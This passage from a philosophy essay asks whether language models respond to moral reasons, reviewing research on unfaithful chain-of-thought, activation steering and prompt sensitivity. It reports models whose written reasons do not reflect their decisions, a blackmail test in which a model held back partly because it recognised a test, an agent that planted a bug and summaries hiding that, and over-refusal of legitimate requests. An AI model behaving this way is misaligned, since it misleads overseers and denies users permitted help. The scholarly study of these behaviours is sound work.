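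B might also treat the added sentence as an implied instruction. People who plan to break into a flat rarely volunteer that a court has told them to stay away, so the prompt resembles a safety test in which the tester expects a refusal. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a related effect, in which models reasoning in writing about moral choices often treated worked examples in the prompt as evidence of a hidden rule for the task. An instruction can itself be a reason, and any sort of reason counts for weak reactivity. A model that refused because of an implied instruction might therefore still meet the condition, even though it would not have refused for the tenant's sake.

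Researchers can try to separate these explanations by studying how a model arrives at its decision. The two main kinds of evidence are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

A model may write in its reasoning that it will refuse because the tenant is in danger, but this may not be why it refuses. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produces the answer, and often they don't. According to *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length, routinely write reasoning that does not reflect how they reach their answers. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* concludes that a model's moral justifications could therefore be fluent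 but have no causal connection to its outputs.

A common test plants a cue in a multiple-choice question and, if the cue influences the model's answer, checks whether the model mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning, so this training seems to help a great deal. The kind of cue also matters. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), R1 solved 445 logic puzzles, some with hints, and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted cues.

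In some cases the model seems to decide before it writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied decisions about whether to make a tool call. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the decision from the model's activations. The probe could sometimes predict the decision with high confidence before the model had written any reasoning. To test whether this early signal influenced the decision, they shifted the activations along the direction the probe had found, a technique called steering. This changed the decision in between 7 and 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for answers to questions. When steering led models to a wrong answer, their reasoning sometimes used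 false premises, sometimes reached a conclusion that didn't follow, and quite often did both.

Other results suggest a later decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes at several points in a model's reasoning to predict whether it would act or abstain. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random case of one decision above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probes scored at most 0.68, about as well as a prediction from the text alone. At the end they scored 0.976. *Why2Speak* warns that probes placed after the reasoning may pick up information the model has just written, so the jump doesn't show exactly when the decision formed. Still, the jump is hard to reconcile with the idea that models always decide before they reason.

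The written reasoning can also affect the decision. For *MoReBench* (2025), human experts wrote arguments for both possible actions in 30 moral cases, and the researchers replaced three models' own reasoning with these arguments. Arguments for the opposite action could change the model's choice, and *MoReBench* concludes that the reasoning was "moderately faithful". However, a model might follow an inserted argument because of its conclusion, without weighing the considerations in it.

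A model's written reasoning can also pass on influences that are not reasons. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered models towards states such as fear while the models made choices about risk. The paper reports that, in several tasks, steering only the written reasoning had much the same effect as steering everything the model produced. Much of the influence on the choice therefore seems to have passed through the reasoning, even though an artificially induced fear is not a reason to turn down a good bet.

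A model that decides early may still have acted for a reason. People often see at once that they should refuse something and find the words later, and weak reactivity doesn't require an agent to deliberate in words. The steering results are more damaging because the experimenters know what changed the decision. When the model then gives some other reason, that reason isn't what changed it. So a model's explanation alone can't establish that the fourth clause holds.

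### Internal representations

Intervening on a model's activations is a more direct test. If a model refuses because it recognises a danger, removing its representation of the danger without changing the prompt should make it refuse less often.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) applies this idea to refusals. Chat software adds fixed markers after each user's instruction, and these contain no reason to comply or refuse. Removing the markers lowered a Llama 3 model's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96 to 58.9 per cent, and lowered the rates of a Llama 2 and a Qwen2 model by about 15 and 17 percentage points, even though the instructions were just as harmful as before. Activations at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the markers clustered by whether the model would refuse it, and the two groupings did not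 always agree.

This resembles the difference between receptivity and reactivity, since a model can register that a request is harmful and still comply. But steering the activations towards harmfulness could make the models refuse, which suggests that the representation of harm helps to cause refusals.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a much broader set of such experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They could then see which words were active inside the model, even if it never wrote them, and could swap or delete those words. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" was active, and swapping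 it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

In one of their examples, they told the model that it had previously chosen option A and that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad, then had it consider whether to repeat or switch. After the happy outcome, words such as "repeat" were active and the model chose A, while after the sad one, words such as "switch" were active and it chose B. When the researchers swapped these words between the two cases, both choices reversed. The information in the prompt therefore affected the choice through a representation of what to do about it, which is much closer to acting for a reason than anything in the hash program. But the setting was artificial, and we can't tell from a single pair of prompts how often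 prompts affect choices this way.

The same researchers found that a concept can be active without affecting the output. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" was active whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap. So finding "danger" among the active words before a refusal would not show that the danger led to the refusal. A researcher would have to remove the word and see whether the refusal disappeared.

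Gurnee and colleagues did something like this in a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the prompt, and when the researchers deleted these and related words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its restraint thus depended partly on recognising that the situation was a test. But in most of the altered runs, it still refused and wrote that blackmail is wrong. Every run included an excellent moral reason against blackmail, and an observer who saw only the 180 refusals could not have known that something else contributed to them.

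An experiment on honesty gives better evidence that moral considerations can themselves make the difference. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it without interruptions by asking it to summarise an agent's progress from 27 records in which the agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. On a scale where 0 means openly admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real, the training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers deleted 176 active words to do with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same deletion made no difference to the untrained model, so the deletion is unlikely to have simply damaged the model's ability to write an honest summary. In a second test, on deceptive role-play, the deletion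 reversed only part of the improvement.

The method yields a list of active words but, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, does not show how the model combines them. "Honest" and "fabrication" might both be active whether the model recognises the fabrication as a reason to be open about it or merely associates the two words. The experiments show that representations with moral content can help cause decisions, but not that the model treats that content as a reason.

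### Whether a model can act for reasons at all

Keshet holds that no evidence of this kind could show that current language models are responsible. He argues that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to a course of action, and that this requires intrinsic intentionality, which means having states that are about something for the system itself. A thermometer that shows 22°C has only derived intentionality, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are in the same position, because they learn statistical relations between tokens and neither endorse nor reject what they produce.

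He reaches the same verdict about models that write out their reasoning. A model may generate several explanations and select the most frequent, he says, without understanding them as competing reasons. On the compatibilist view, free will requires only the right kind of causation, typically through a mechanism that responds to reasons. He replies that language models fail even this test, because they do not evaluate reasons or recognise them as reasons. If he is right, no language model satisfies the third or fourth clause of weak reactivity, no matter how its outputs change.

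*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It defends the view that giving and asking for reasons is a social practice in which people keep track of one another's commitments. On this view, people assess a model's outputs as part of the practice, but the model doesn't take part in the assessing.

Functionalists would object that a state is a belief or an intention because of its causal role, meaning what brings it about and what it leads to, whatever the system is made of. Language agents use a language model to act on stored descriptions of their plans and memories. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, on a wide range of theories, they can have beliefs and desires. This conclusion is clearest on theories where having beliefs and desires depends only on behavioural and cognitive dispositions. Functionalists who require a closer match to human psychology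 might reject it, because these systems are built so differently from us.

Sekatskaya makes a related argument about reasons. In her view, an artificial system responds to reasons if it updates its model of the world and systematically changes its behaviour in accordance with facts and norms. She asks why a system that can respond to its users' reasons could not also respond to its own. However, sceptics distinguish acting for reasons from merely acting in accordance with them, so she would need to add something like the fourth clause to her criterion to answer their objection.

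Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on behaviour alone. But many functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, and experiments by Gurnee and colleagues show that representations there can play some of the roles we would expect of recognised reasons. Keshet could accept these findings and still deny that the representations mean anything to the model. The disagreement would then be about whether recognising a reason requires intrinsic intentionality, which Fischer and Ravizza's four clauses don't settle.

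Keshet also points out that a model may say in one conversation that we ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. This is a better objection to regular receptivity than to weak reactivity, because weak reactivity requires only one scenario.

The triviality argument fails on either view. If Keshet is right, prompt-sensitive models are not weakly reactive. If the functionalists are right, some models may well be, but only because a reason influenced a decision in the right way, and a changed output doesn't establish that.

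## Which changes to a prompt alter a model's moral decisions

The triviality argument assumes that almost any change to a prompt-sensitive model's prompt changes its output. Several recent experiments test this on moral decisions, using edits that range from changing the time of day to mentioning a cat falling off a balcony. An edit supports the assumption only if it changes the model's decision, not just the wording of its answer, and does so more often than the decision changes by chance between two runs of the original prompt.

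### Wording and chance

Much of language models' reputation for prompt sensitivity comes from experiments that Sclar and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the researchers changed only features such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. In the worst case, therefore, at least 76 of every 100 questions were marked right under one format and wrong under another.

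But a model's score can change while its answer stays the same. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts to rigid scoring. A scoring program that accepts only "B" will reject "the second option", even though both express the same choice.

Better scoring doesn't explain every case. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that grade other models' outputs, giving them instructions that an automatic measure rated as nearly identical in meaning. Agreement between the resulting grades ranged from 0.0 to 0.7, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This scale can understate agreement when nearly all grades fall into one category, but a value of 0.0 is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on such grades. The study is the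 best evidence for the strong form of the critic's assumption, although it concerns grading and not moral decisions.

Random sampling can also make a model seem sensitive to an edit. If a model chooses an action with probability 0.5, two runs on the same prompt will give different decisions half the time. If the probability is 0.02, they will differ only about 4 per cent of the time. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues found that the models of the time were often close to 0.5 on ambiguous moral dilemmas, so a single pair of answers was weak evidence of an edit's effect. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 mostly newer models on dilemmas from the same collection and found them more decisive. Nineteen of the 22 usually preferred the action that followed the moral rule at stake. Chance changes a decisive model's answer less often, so a change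 is easier to attribute to the edit.

### Edits that leave the reasons alone

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured both chance variation and the effect of edits. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Another model edited each dilemma in 11 ways, and the researchers also varied how they asked for the verdict. The table gives the flip rates, averaged over the four models.

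| Edit | Does it change the reasons? | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a sentence, or change or add a trivial detail | Hardly ever | 7.5% |
| Retell in the first person, without the forum's language | Disputed | 21.3% |
| Retell in the third person | Disputed | 27.3% |
| Add a remark about blame or past behaviour | Sometimes | 10.8% |
| Ask for the explanation before the verdict | No | 22.8% |
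| Move the instructions to the system prompt | No | 22.5% |
| Give the dilemma without any instructions | No, but it changes the task | 55.0% |

The surface edits in the first row are the most clearly irrelevant. A removed sentence might occasionally contain a minor reason, but two reviewers checked 100 dilemmas with all kinds of edits and found that every one preserved the central conflict. More than nine in ten verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits, so the critic's assumption is false for these edits.

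Some of the 7.5 per cent is due to chance. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original dilemma three times, the models gave differing verdicts in 8.3 per cent of cases, and they conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond this noise. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the edits, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to differ from the model's usual verdict, which is how the researchers counted flips. If a model wavers between two verdicts, 8.3 per cent disagreement among three runs implies that a new run would differ from the usual verdict about 3 to 5.5 per cent of the time. Surface edits therefore seem to have a small effect beyond chance. The effect is clearest in GPT-4.1, whose three runs disagreed on only 3.9 per cent of the dilemmas, while surface edits changed 7.3 per cent of its verdicts.

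Verdicts were much less stable in unclear cases. Across all the edits to the dilemmas themselves, verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent for verdicts that blamed everyone. In 42 per cent of flips the change was minor, because the model still blamed or still cleared the narrator, as when it switched from "everyone" to "the narrator alone". If we describe the action simply as blaming or not blaming the narrator, the flip rate across these edits falls from 12.4 to about 7 per cent.

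More vivid distractions can have a larger effect. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) assembled 30 short stories and 30 pictures with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant mood. They placed a story, for example about a picnic or a foul smell, before each of 1,367 moral scenarios, with the word "Later" in between. In easy scenarios, such as a choice between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, less likely to follow the moral rule, by more than 30 percentage points on average. The much larger GPT-4.1 showed no statistically significant change in several of the tests. Unpleasant pictures, tested on two small models, lowered the probability by little more than one percentage point at most.

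Most of the fall in Llama-3.2-3B probably came from the presence of any story at all, rather than from unpleasantness, because pleasant and neutral stories lowered the probability too. Unpleasant stories did not lower it by much more than 10 points compared with neutral ones in any model. These figures are changes in probability, not flip rates. An average fall of 30 points could come from complete reversals in three scenarios out of ten, or from a smaller shift in every scenario that never changes which action the model prefers.

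Whether all the stories were irrelevant is also debatable. Shaw and colleagues left out events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their ordinary duties, but they acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective. In its reasoning for one case, Qwen3-4B wrote that the story described a roommate who didn't care about cleanliness, so the user might be in a bad mood. The model seemed to be predicting what the user would do, and the story is relevant to that even if it is irrelevant to what the user ought to do.

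When models could reason at length, the effect of the stories in easy scenarios shrank but did not disappear. Instructing them to ignore irrelevant circumstances helped less, and the effect grew in two of the models.

### Changing the narrator or the instructions

Retelling a dilemma from another point of view changes about a quarter of verdicts. Although the events are the same, a change of narrator can give a judge a reason to believe more or less of the story. People who describe their own quarrels have a motive to leave out whatever makes them look bad, so a sensible judge could trust a neutral account more.

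This explanation fits the results poorly. If the models were making allowances for self-serving narrators, a neutral retelling should lead them to blame the other party more often. But verdicts that blamed only one side became rarer, whichever side it was, and verdicts that blamed everyone or no one became more common. The first-person retelling also changed 21.3 per cent of verdicts, even though it kept the self-interested narrator and mainly removed the forum's language, ending with "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's cruder question. Perhaps the forum's language leads models to imitate its usual verdicts. Whatever the cause, much of this sensitivity is unlikely to be a response to reasons.

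The placement of the instructions also affected the verdicts. When the researchers moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the whole conversation, GPT-4.1 changed 39 per cent of its verdicts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed only 11 per cent. The move told the models nothing new about the dilemma. Chance can't explain GPT-4.1's changes, because it was the most consistent of the four models when the prompt stayed the same.

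Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the procedure matters more than anything else they varied. However, they tested changes of procedure on a sample with equal numbers of GPT-4.1's original verdicts in each of the four categories of blame. In the full collection, 55.6 per cent of verdicts blamed only the other party, and these are the most stable. The sample therefore has a larger share of easily changed verdicts, which inflates the flip rates for changes of procedure relative to those for changes to the dilemma.

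The 55 per cent rate for dilemmas without instructions needs even more caution. When nobody asked them to assign blame, the models often offered sympathy and practical advice. They blamed the narrator alone in 9.2 per cent of cases, down from 38.2 per cent, and gave no verdict in about a fifth. A person might likewise console a friend whose conduct they would criticise if asked to judge it. The models were performing a different task, so counting this simply as the opposite decision would be misleading. Another model also had to sort the free-form answers into categories of blame, and even two human annotators agreed on only 66.1 per cent of a sample.

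### Edits that add a reason

The critic needs only one edit that adds a reason and changes a model's decision. Some of the remarks that van Nuenen and Sachdeva inserted do add a reason. For example, "They've done this kind of thing before" is a fact about the other party that could properly affect the verdict. But "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" is at best indirect evidence, and "I don't think I did anything wrong here" is hardly evidence at all.

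The last remark still affected the verdicts, turning them against the narrator. In one dilemma, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him. The 10.8 per cent flip rate for these remarks therefore includes responses to the narrator's tone as well as to evidence.

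Sauter and Schirmer focused on edits known to influence human judgment. In one of their 302 base dilemmas, the reader can save hostages only by killing a gang's leader. The first type of edit states the benefits of breaking a moral rule, here that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The second type describes suffering, such as the hostages' terrified screams, and the third replaces the strangers with the reader's own family. Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 answers for each version of a dilemma, using three forms of the question and both orders of the options. Averaging these answers removes most of the influence of wording and chance.

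Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by an average of 5 to 15 percentage points. Some individual changes were much larger. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm, stating the consequences completely reversed some models' preferences.

It is debatable whether these edits add reasons. The gang's future crimes are a new consideration, but anyone could have guessed that the hostages might die. Suffering counts morally on almost any view, though the reader already knows that hostages are likely to be afraid. Moral theories disagree about whether we may break a rule for our family that we may not break for strangers. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the family edit shifted people's choices the most, by about 12 points, and stating the consequences shifted them the least, by about 8 points.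 Most models' choices shifted the most when the consequences were stated. But influencing people doesn't make an edit a reason, since a bad mood influences them too.

Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no morally irrelevant edits for comparison. This matters because, in experiments by Shaw and colleagues, adding any story made Llama-3.2-3B less likely to follow moral rules. Sauter and Schirmer's edits about consequences and suffering make a dilemma 10 to 13 words longer on average, so some models may partly be reacting to the extra text. Length is less likely to explain reactions to the family edit, which mostly swaps a few words and adds little text. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a suitable control, in which a model adds details about a non-moral feature to a story without changing the existing wording.

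The number of lives at stake is a less disputed reason. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) varied this number in 640 scenarios about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. In every model they tested, the written reasoning appealed more to outcomes when the groups differed in size than when they were equal. The difference in size therefore affected which considerations the models mentioned, but this is not yet evidence that it affected whom they chose to save.

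*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of a decisive fact on recent models. It includes 285 prompts in which a person or animal faces little danger while an object is about to be damaged, and the model has to say which it would deal with first. In one prompt, a healthy cat jumps from a table onto a thick carpet as a porcelain cup slips towards a tiled floor. Across these prompts, with each model at its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first in 31 per cent of its responses, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 14 per cent and GLM 5.3 Flash in 18 per cent.

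The researchers then reversed the danger in ten prompts. The cat now falls from a high balcony towards a stone courtyard, while the cup falls into a padded box. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the endangered person or animal in all 40 of their responses, and GLM 5.3 Flash did so in 95 per cent. In another ten prompts, the researchers replaced the person or animal with a sturdy object, such as a rubber ball. All three models then chose the fragile object at least 95 per cent of the time.

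These effects are much larger than the 5 to 15 points Sauter and Schirmer found, probably because the facts here are decisive. "Your family" is one consideration among several in a hard dilemma, whereas there is little reason to favor a padded cup over a cat falling from a balcony. The comparison is rough, because only ten prompts reversed the danger and the edit changed the situation of both the cat and the cup. Even so, a model that ignored the danger could not have produced these results.

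Li and colleagues also show why repeated samples are necessary. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choice in all four runs on 92 per cent of the original prompts, so most of the 31 per cent of responses in which it put the person or animal first come from scenes where it did so consistently. Qwen3.5-27B put them first in 47 per cent of its responses but did so at least once on 83 per cent of the prompts, so it must often have made different choices across runs of the same prompt.

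A further experiment edited the models' written reasoning instead of the prompt. Inserting the principle that people or animals come before property made four models 19 to 38 percentage points more likely to choose the person or animal. Inserting reminders of the relevant facts shifted choices towards the object, by about 5 points at most. When three Qwen models had written a version of the principle themselves, neutralising it made them about 10 to 15 points less likely to choose the person or animal, but paraphrasing it did not. The decision thus depended more on the principle's meaning than on its wording, which would not be true of the hash program.

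### Decisions that persist without their reason

A model can also respond too little to changes in the reasons. In another prompt by Li and colleagues, a girl is playing safely in ankle-deep seawater, and a professional camera is lying in the water. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to move the girl before retrieving the camera and gave the reason that "human safety takes priority over equipment". That principle is a good reason to move someone who is in danger, but the girl was already safe.

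None of the four people who rated the prompts ever chose the person or animal first. Their contrast with the model is less striking because the researchers selected scenes partly by whether earlier reviewers would deal with the object first. The researchers also don't claim that saving the camera is morally better. One could defend the model's choice as a precaution, since a mistake about a child would be far worse than a ruined camera. But this defence is harder to make for a Labrador standing in five centimetres of clean water when the alternative is rescuing an e-book reader.

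Refusals show a similar rigidity. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) created 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule. In some, the rule was just and there was no good reason to break it. In the others, the authority behind the rule was illegitimate, its content was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One user, for example, was a journalist trying to evade censorship under an authoritarian government. The researchers used another model to discard cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, or in which the requested method, such as forgery, would itself be a reason to refuse.

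The study covered 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests about undermined rules, although in most cases their responses engaged with the consideration that undermined the rule. Many refused even when helping required no dangerous knowledge. Rule-breaking in a request seems to strongly influence these models' decisions, whether or not the rule deserves obedience.

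To work out how much the defects in the rules mattered, we need to compare this refusal rate with the rate for just rules. If the models refused 76 per cent of requests to break just rules, the defects made almost no difference, but if they refused all of them, the defects led the models to help in about a quarter of cases. The just and unjust rules also appear in different stories, so a more direct test would keep the journalist's request the same and change only whether the law protects citizens or silences critics.

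Models sometimes seem to refuse requests because of words associated with harm. Pattison and colleagues describe earlier benchmarks of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a shopkeeper asking which popular shoplifting methods to look out for. They cite a study of 32 models in which models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A model that refuses the shopkeeper may be responding to the word "shoplifting", just as a model might respond to "court order" in a question about locks.

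Sauter and Schirmer found two further kinds of case in which people changed their choices but most models barely changed theirs. One involved vivid descriptions of agony in cases of assisted death. The other involved explicit commands, such as an order for soldiers to stand down while civilians were at risk. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that safety training and training to follow instructions may explain the difference. If so, developers may have made some of the models' decisions resistant to the same considerations that would change a person's mind.

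### How much of the assumption survives

Trivial edits to everyday dilemmas left more than nine in ten verdicts unchanged, even in models several generations older than GPT-5.6 Sol. The assumption that almost any edit changes a model's output is therefore too strong for moral decisions. Edits that add no reason have large effects mainly in small models, in unclear cases, and when researchers change how they ask for the decision.

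The critic's weaker claim, that any given decision would change under some edit that adds a reason, has better support, at least for many ordinary decisions. When Li and colleagues put the cat in serious danger, recent models almost always chose to save it. But the claim covers every decision, including refusals that developers have trained models to maintain against argument. Models whose decisions didn't change when the prompt described agony might still approve an assisted death if the prompt said that it was legal and that two doctors had agreed. The published edits don't settle whether the claim holds for every decision, and no finite number of failed edits could prove that no other edit would succeed.

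For the same reason, even a very high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model lacks weak reactivity. A high flip rate is also poor evidence that a model has it, because merely moving the instructions to the system prompt flipped many verdicts too.

A more informative experiment would take one decision, add a sufficient reason to some prompts and irrelevant material of the same length to others, and run every version many times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva come close to this design, but their added remarks mix reasons with rhetoric. Sauter and Schirmer sample repeatedly but include no irrelevant edits, and Pattison and colleagues compare different requests instead of edited versions of the same request. Even the ideal experiment would measure only the effect of adding the reason and how far it exceeds the effect of irrelevant edits, not whether the model acted for the reason.

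Most of these experiments also ask for a verdict or a hypothetical choice. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, said it would save the falling cat but did not have to act. The refusals that Pattison and colleagues collected are closer to real actions, because a model that refuses to help actually withholds help. They are also the decisions that models most often left unchanged when given a good reason to change them.

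## Whether a changed prompt leaves the same mechanism at work

GPT-5.6 Sol usually put objects before people and animals that were safe, but it always put the people and animals first when Li and colleagues placed them in danger. We can count the new choices as reactions by the model that made the old ones only if we assume that the same kind of mechanism produced both. The second clause of weak reactivity requires this, and the critic has so far taken it for granted. The assumption seems reasonable for two short prompts about a cat and a cup, but less so when an edit gives the model a new character or makes it reason at length before it answers.

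### Why the mechanism has to stay the same

Fischer and Ravizza use other scenarios only to learn about the process that actually produced an action. If a different process operates in the other scenario, we learn about that process instead. In the case of Sam and the mayor, Fischer and Ravizza hold that ordinary practical reasoning leads to the actual shooting, while a "manipulation mechanism" would operate if Jack's device took over. On their view, what the device would make Sam do therefore doesn't count against his reasoning.

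The agent's circumstances, on the other hand, can change a great deal. Cohen (2015), in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Time Travel*, imagines a world in which people can kill by willing it, and their victims can survive by willing the attempt away. Zoe travels back twenty years and tries to kill her younger self, who wills the attempt away. The young Zoe could not have let this attacker succeed, since the attacker would then never have existed. Cohen infers that there is no scenario in which the young Zoe's mechanism leads her to do otherwise, even though her mind is just as it would be if the attacker were a stranger.

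Cyr and Tognazzini, in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, reply that the same type of mechanism could lead her to let an enemy soldier kill her for the good of her community. The attacker and the incentives would differ, but she would decide in the same way.

We can usually distinguish a person's way of deciding from the situation they are in. This is harder with a language model, because the prompt describes the situation and may also shape how the model decides.

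### Why there is no general rule

Fischer and Ravizza admit they have no worked-out theory of how to tell mechanisms apart. They rely on distinctions that seem natural, try to apply them consistently, and ask readers to judge their account by how well it handles hard cases.

The philosopher Michael Bratman challenged Fischer and Ravizza with the case of Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists have secretly implanted a strong urge to hit her friend. He pointed out that we can't define a manipulation mechanism by the way the urge now motivates her or by the history of its implantation. They replied that it is "tolerably clear" that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning with crucial inputs that someone has implanted by direct manipulation. This judgement about one example doesn't tell us how to classify a new one.

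Fischer and Ravizza do state one constraint, which Cohen quotes from page 47 of their book. A mechanism is relevant to an agent's control over an action only if its operation does not entail that the action occurs. "Reasoning that ends in shooting the mayor" therefore can't be Sam's mechanism, since it could never operate without the shooting. Cohen notes that this condition is only necessary and that Fischer and Ravizza give no sufficient one. Others have tried to do better. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms*, for example, offers a common-sense account of which kinds of mechanism matter to responsibility, although it also requires more control than Fischer and Ravizza do.

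A very strong incentive is one of the unclear cases. Fischer and Ravizza say that Judith, with her actual mechanism held fixed, would resist her urge if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. So they don't think an enormous incentive is enough by itself to replace a mechanism. But suppose the threat also gave Judith a power of concentration she never has otherwise. One could argue that she would then be deciding by a different kind of mechanism, or that the extra focus is part of ordinary deliberation, since people normally concentrate harder when more is at stake. The appeal to natural distinctions doesn't settle which description is right.

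### Candidates in a language model

At least five things could count as the mechanism that produces a model's decision. They differ in which edits to the prompt leave them in place.

| Mechanism | Edits that keep it | Edits that replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trained network | All of them | None, since only further training changes the weights |
| The network with its system prompt | Edits to the user's messages | Edits to the standing instructions, including any character they assign |
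| The network with or without step-by-step reasoning | Edits that leave the way of answering alone | Edits that start or stop the reasoning |
| A particular internal circuit | Edits after which the same circuit still produces the decision | Edits that shift the decision to another circuit |
| A single conversation | Edits to the latest message | Edits to anything earlier |

The simplest choice is to treat the whole network as the mechanism, because its weights are the same for every prompt. This is like treating a person's whole brain as the mechanism, which Fischer and Ravizza don't do. They count Sam's deliberation and his control by Jack's device as different mechanisms, even though he would use the same brain in both cases.

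A second problem is that a long prompt can teach a model something new. Suppose a model explains how to open the lock of a flat even though the user has mentioned a restraining order. The critic then puts a thousand examples before the request, each showing an assistant refusing because of a court order, and the model now refuses too. If the mechanism is the whole network, this refusal can count toward weak reactivity. But it may show only that the model could acquire a way of responding to court orders, just as a callous person might come to respond to other people's pain after years of moral education. We wouldn't normally say that the person had this capacity before the education.

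The system prompt could be part of the mechanism because it often determines how a model treats everything else. Sekatskaya, however, points out that models read their safety instructions afresh with every prompt and have to interpret them, whereas an elevator is safe because of how its parts fit together. On her description, the instructions resemble an employer's orders, which give an employee new reasons without changing how the employee decides. Moving the instructions into the system prompt would then leave the mechanism as it was, even though doing so changed 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment.

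This description fits some system prompts better than others. "Tenants in this building have reported break-ins" gives a model a fact to consider. "You are a locksmith who never asks questions" is an instruction to ignore facts it would otherwise consider, which is closer to what the scientists did to Judith. In people, we can often tell these two kinds of influence apart because testimony reaches someone through their senses and an implanted urge does not. Both sentences reach the model as tokens, so we can't tell them apart by how they arrive.

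Steering, in which researchers alter a model's activations directly, closely resembles the electronic manipulation that Fischer and Ravizza treat as a different mechanism. A refusal caused by steering therefore shouldn't count as the one scenario that weak reactivity requires, although steering can reveal which representations affect a model's ordinary decisions.

It also seems natural to distinguish an immediate answer from one that follows long written reasoning, as we distinguish a person's snap judgement from deliberation. Adding the restraining order to a request would usually keep the mechanism the same, while adding "answer in one word" might change it. But a reason can itself change how a model answers. A model might answer most requests immediately but reason for several pages when a prompt mentions danger. If it refuses only after such reasoning, the reason for refusing has also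 triggered the process that led to the refusal. Judith's extra concentration raises the same problem, but an observer can measure the model's extra reasoning.

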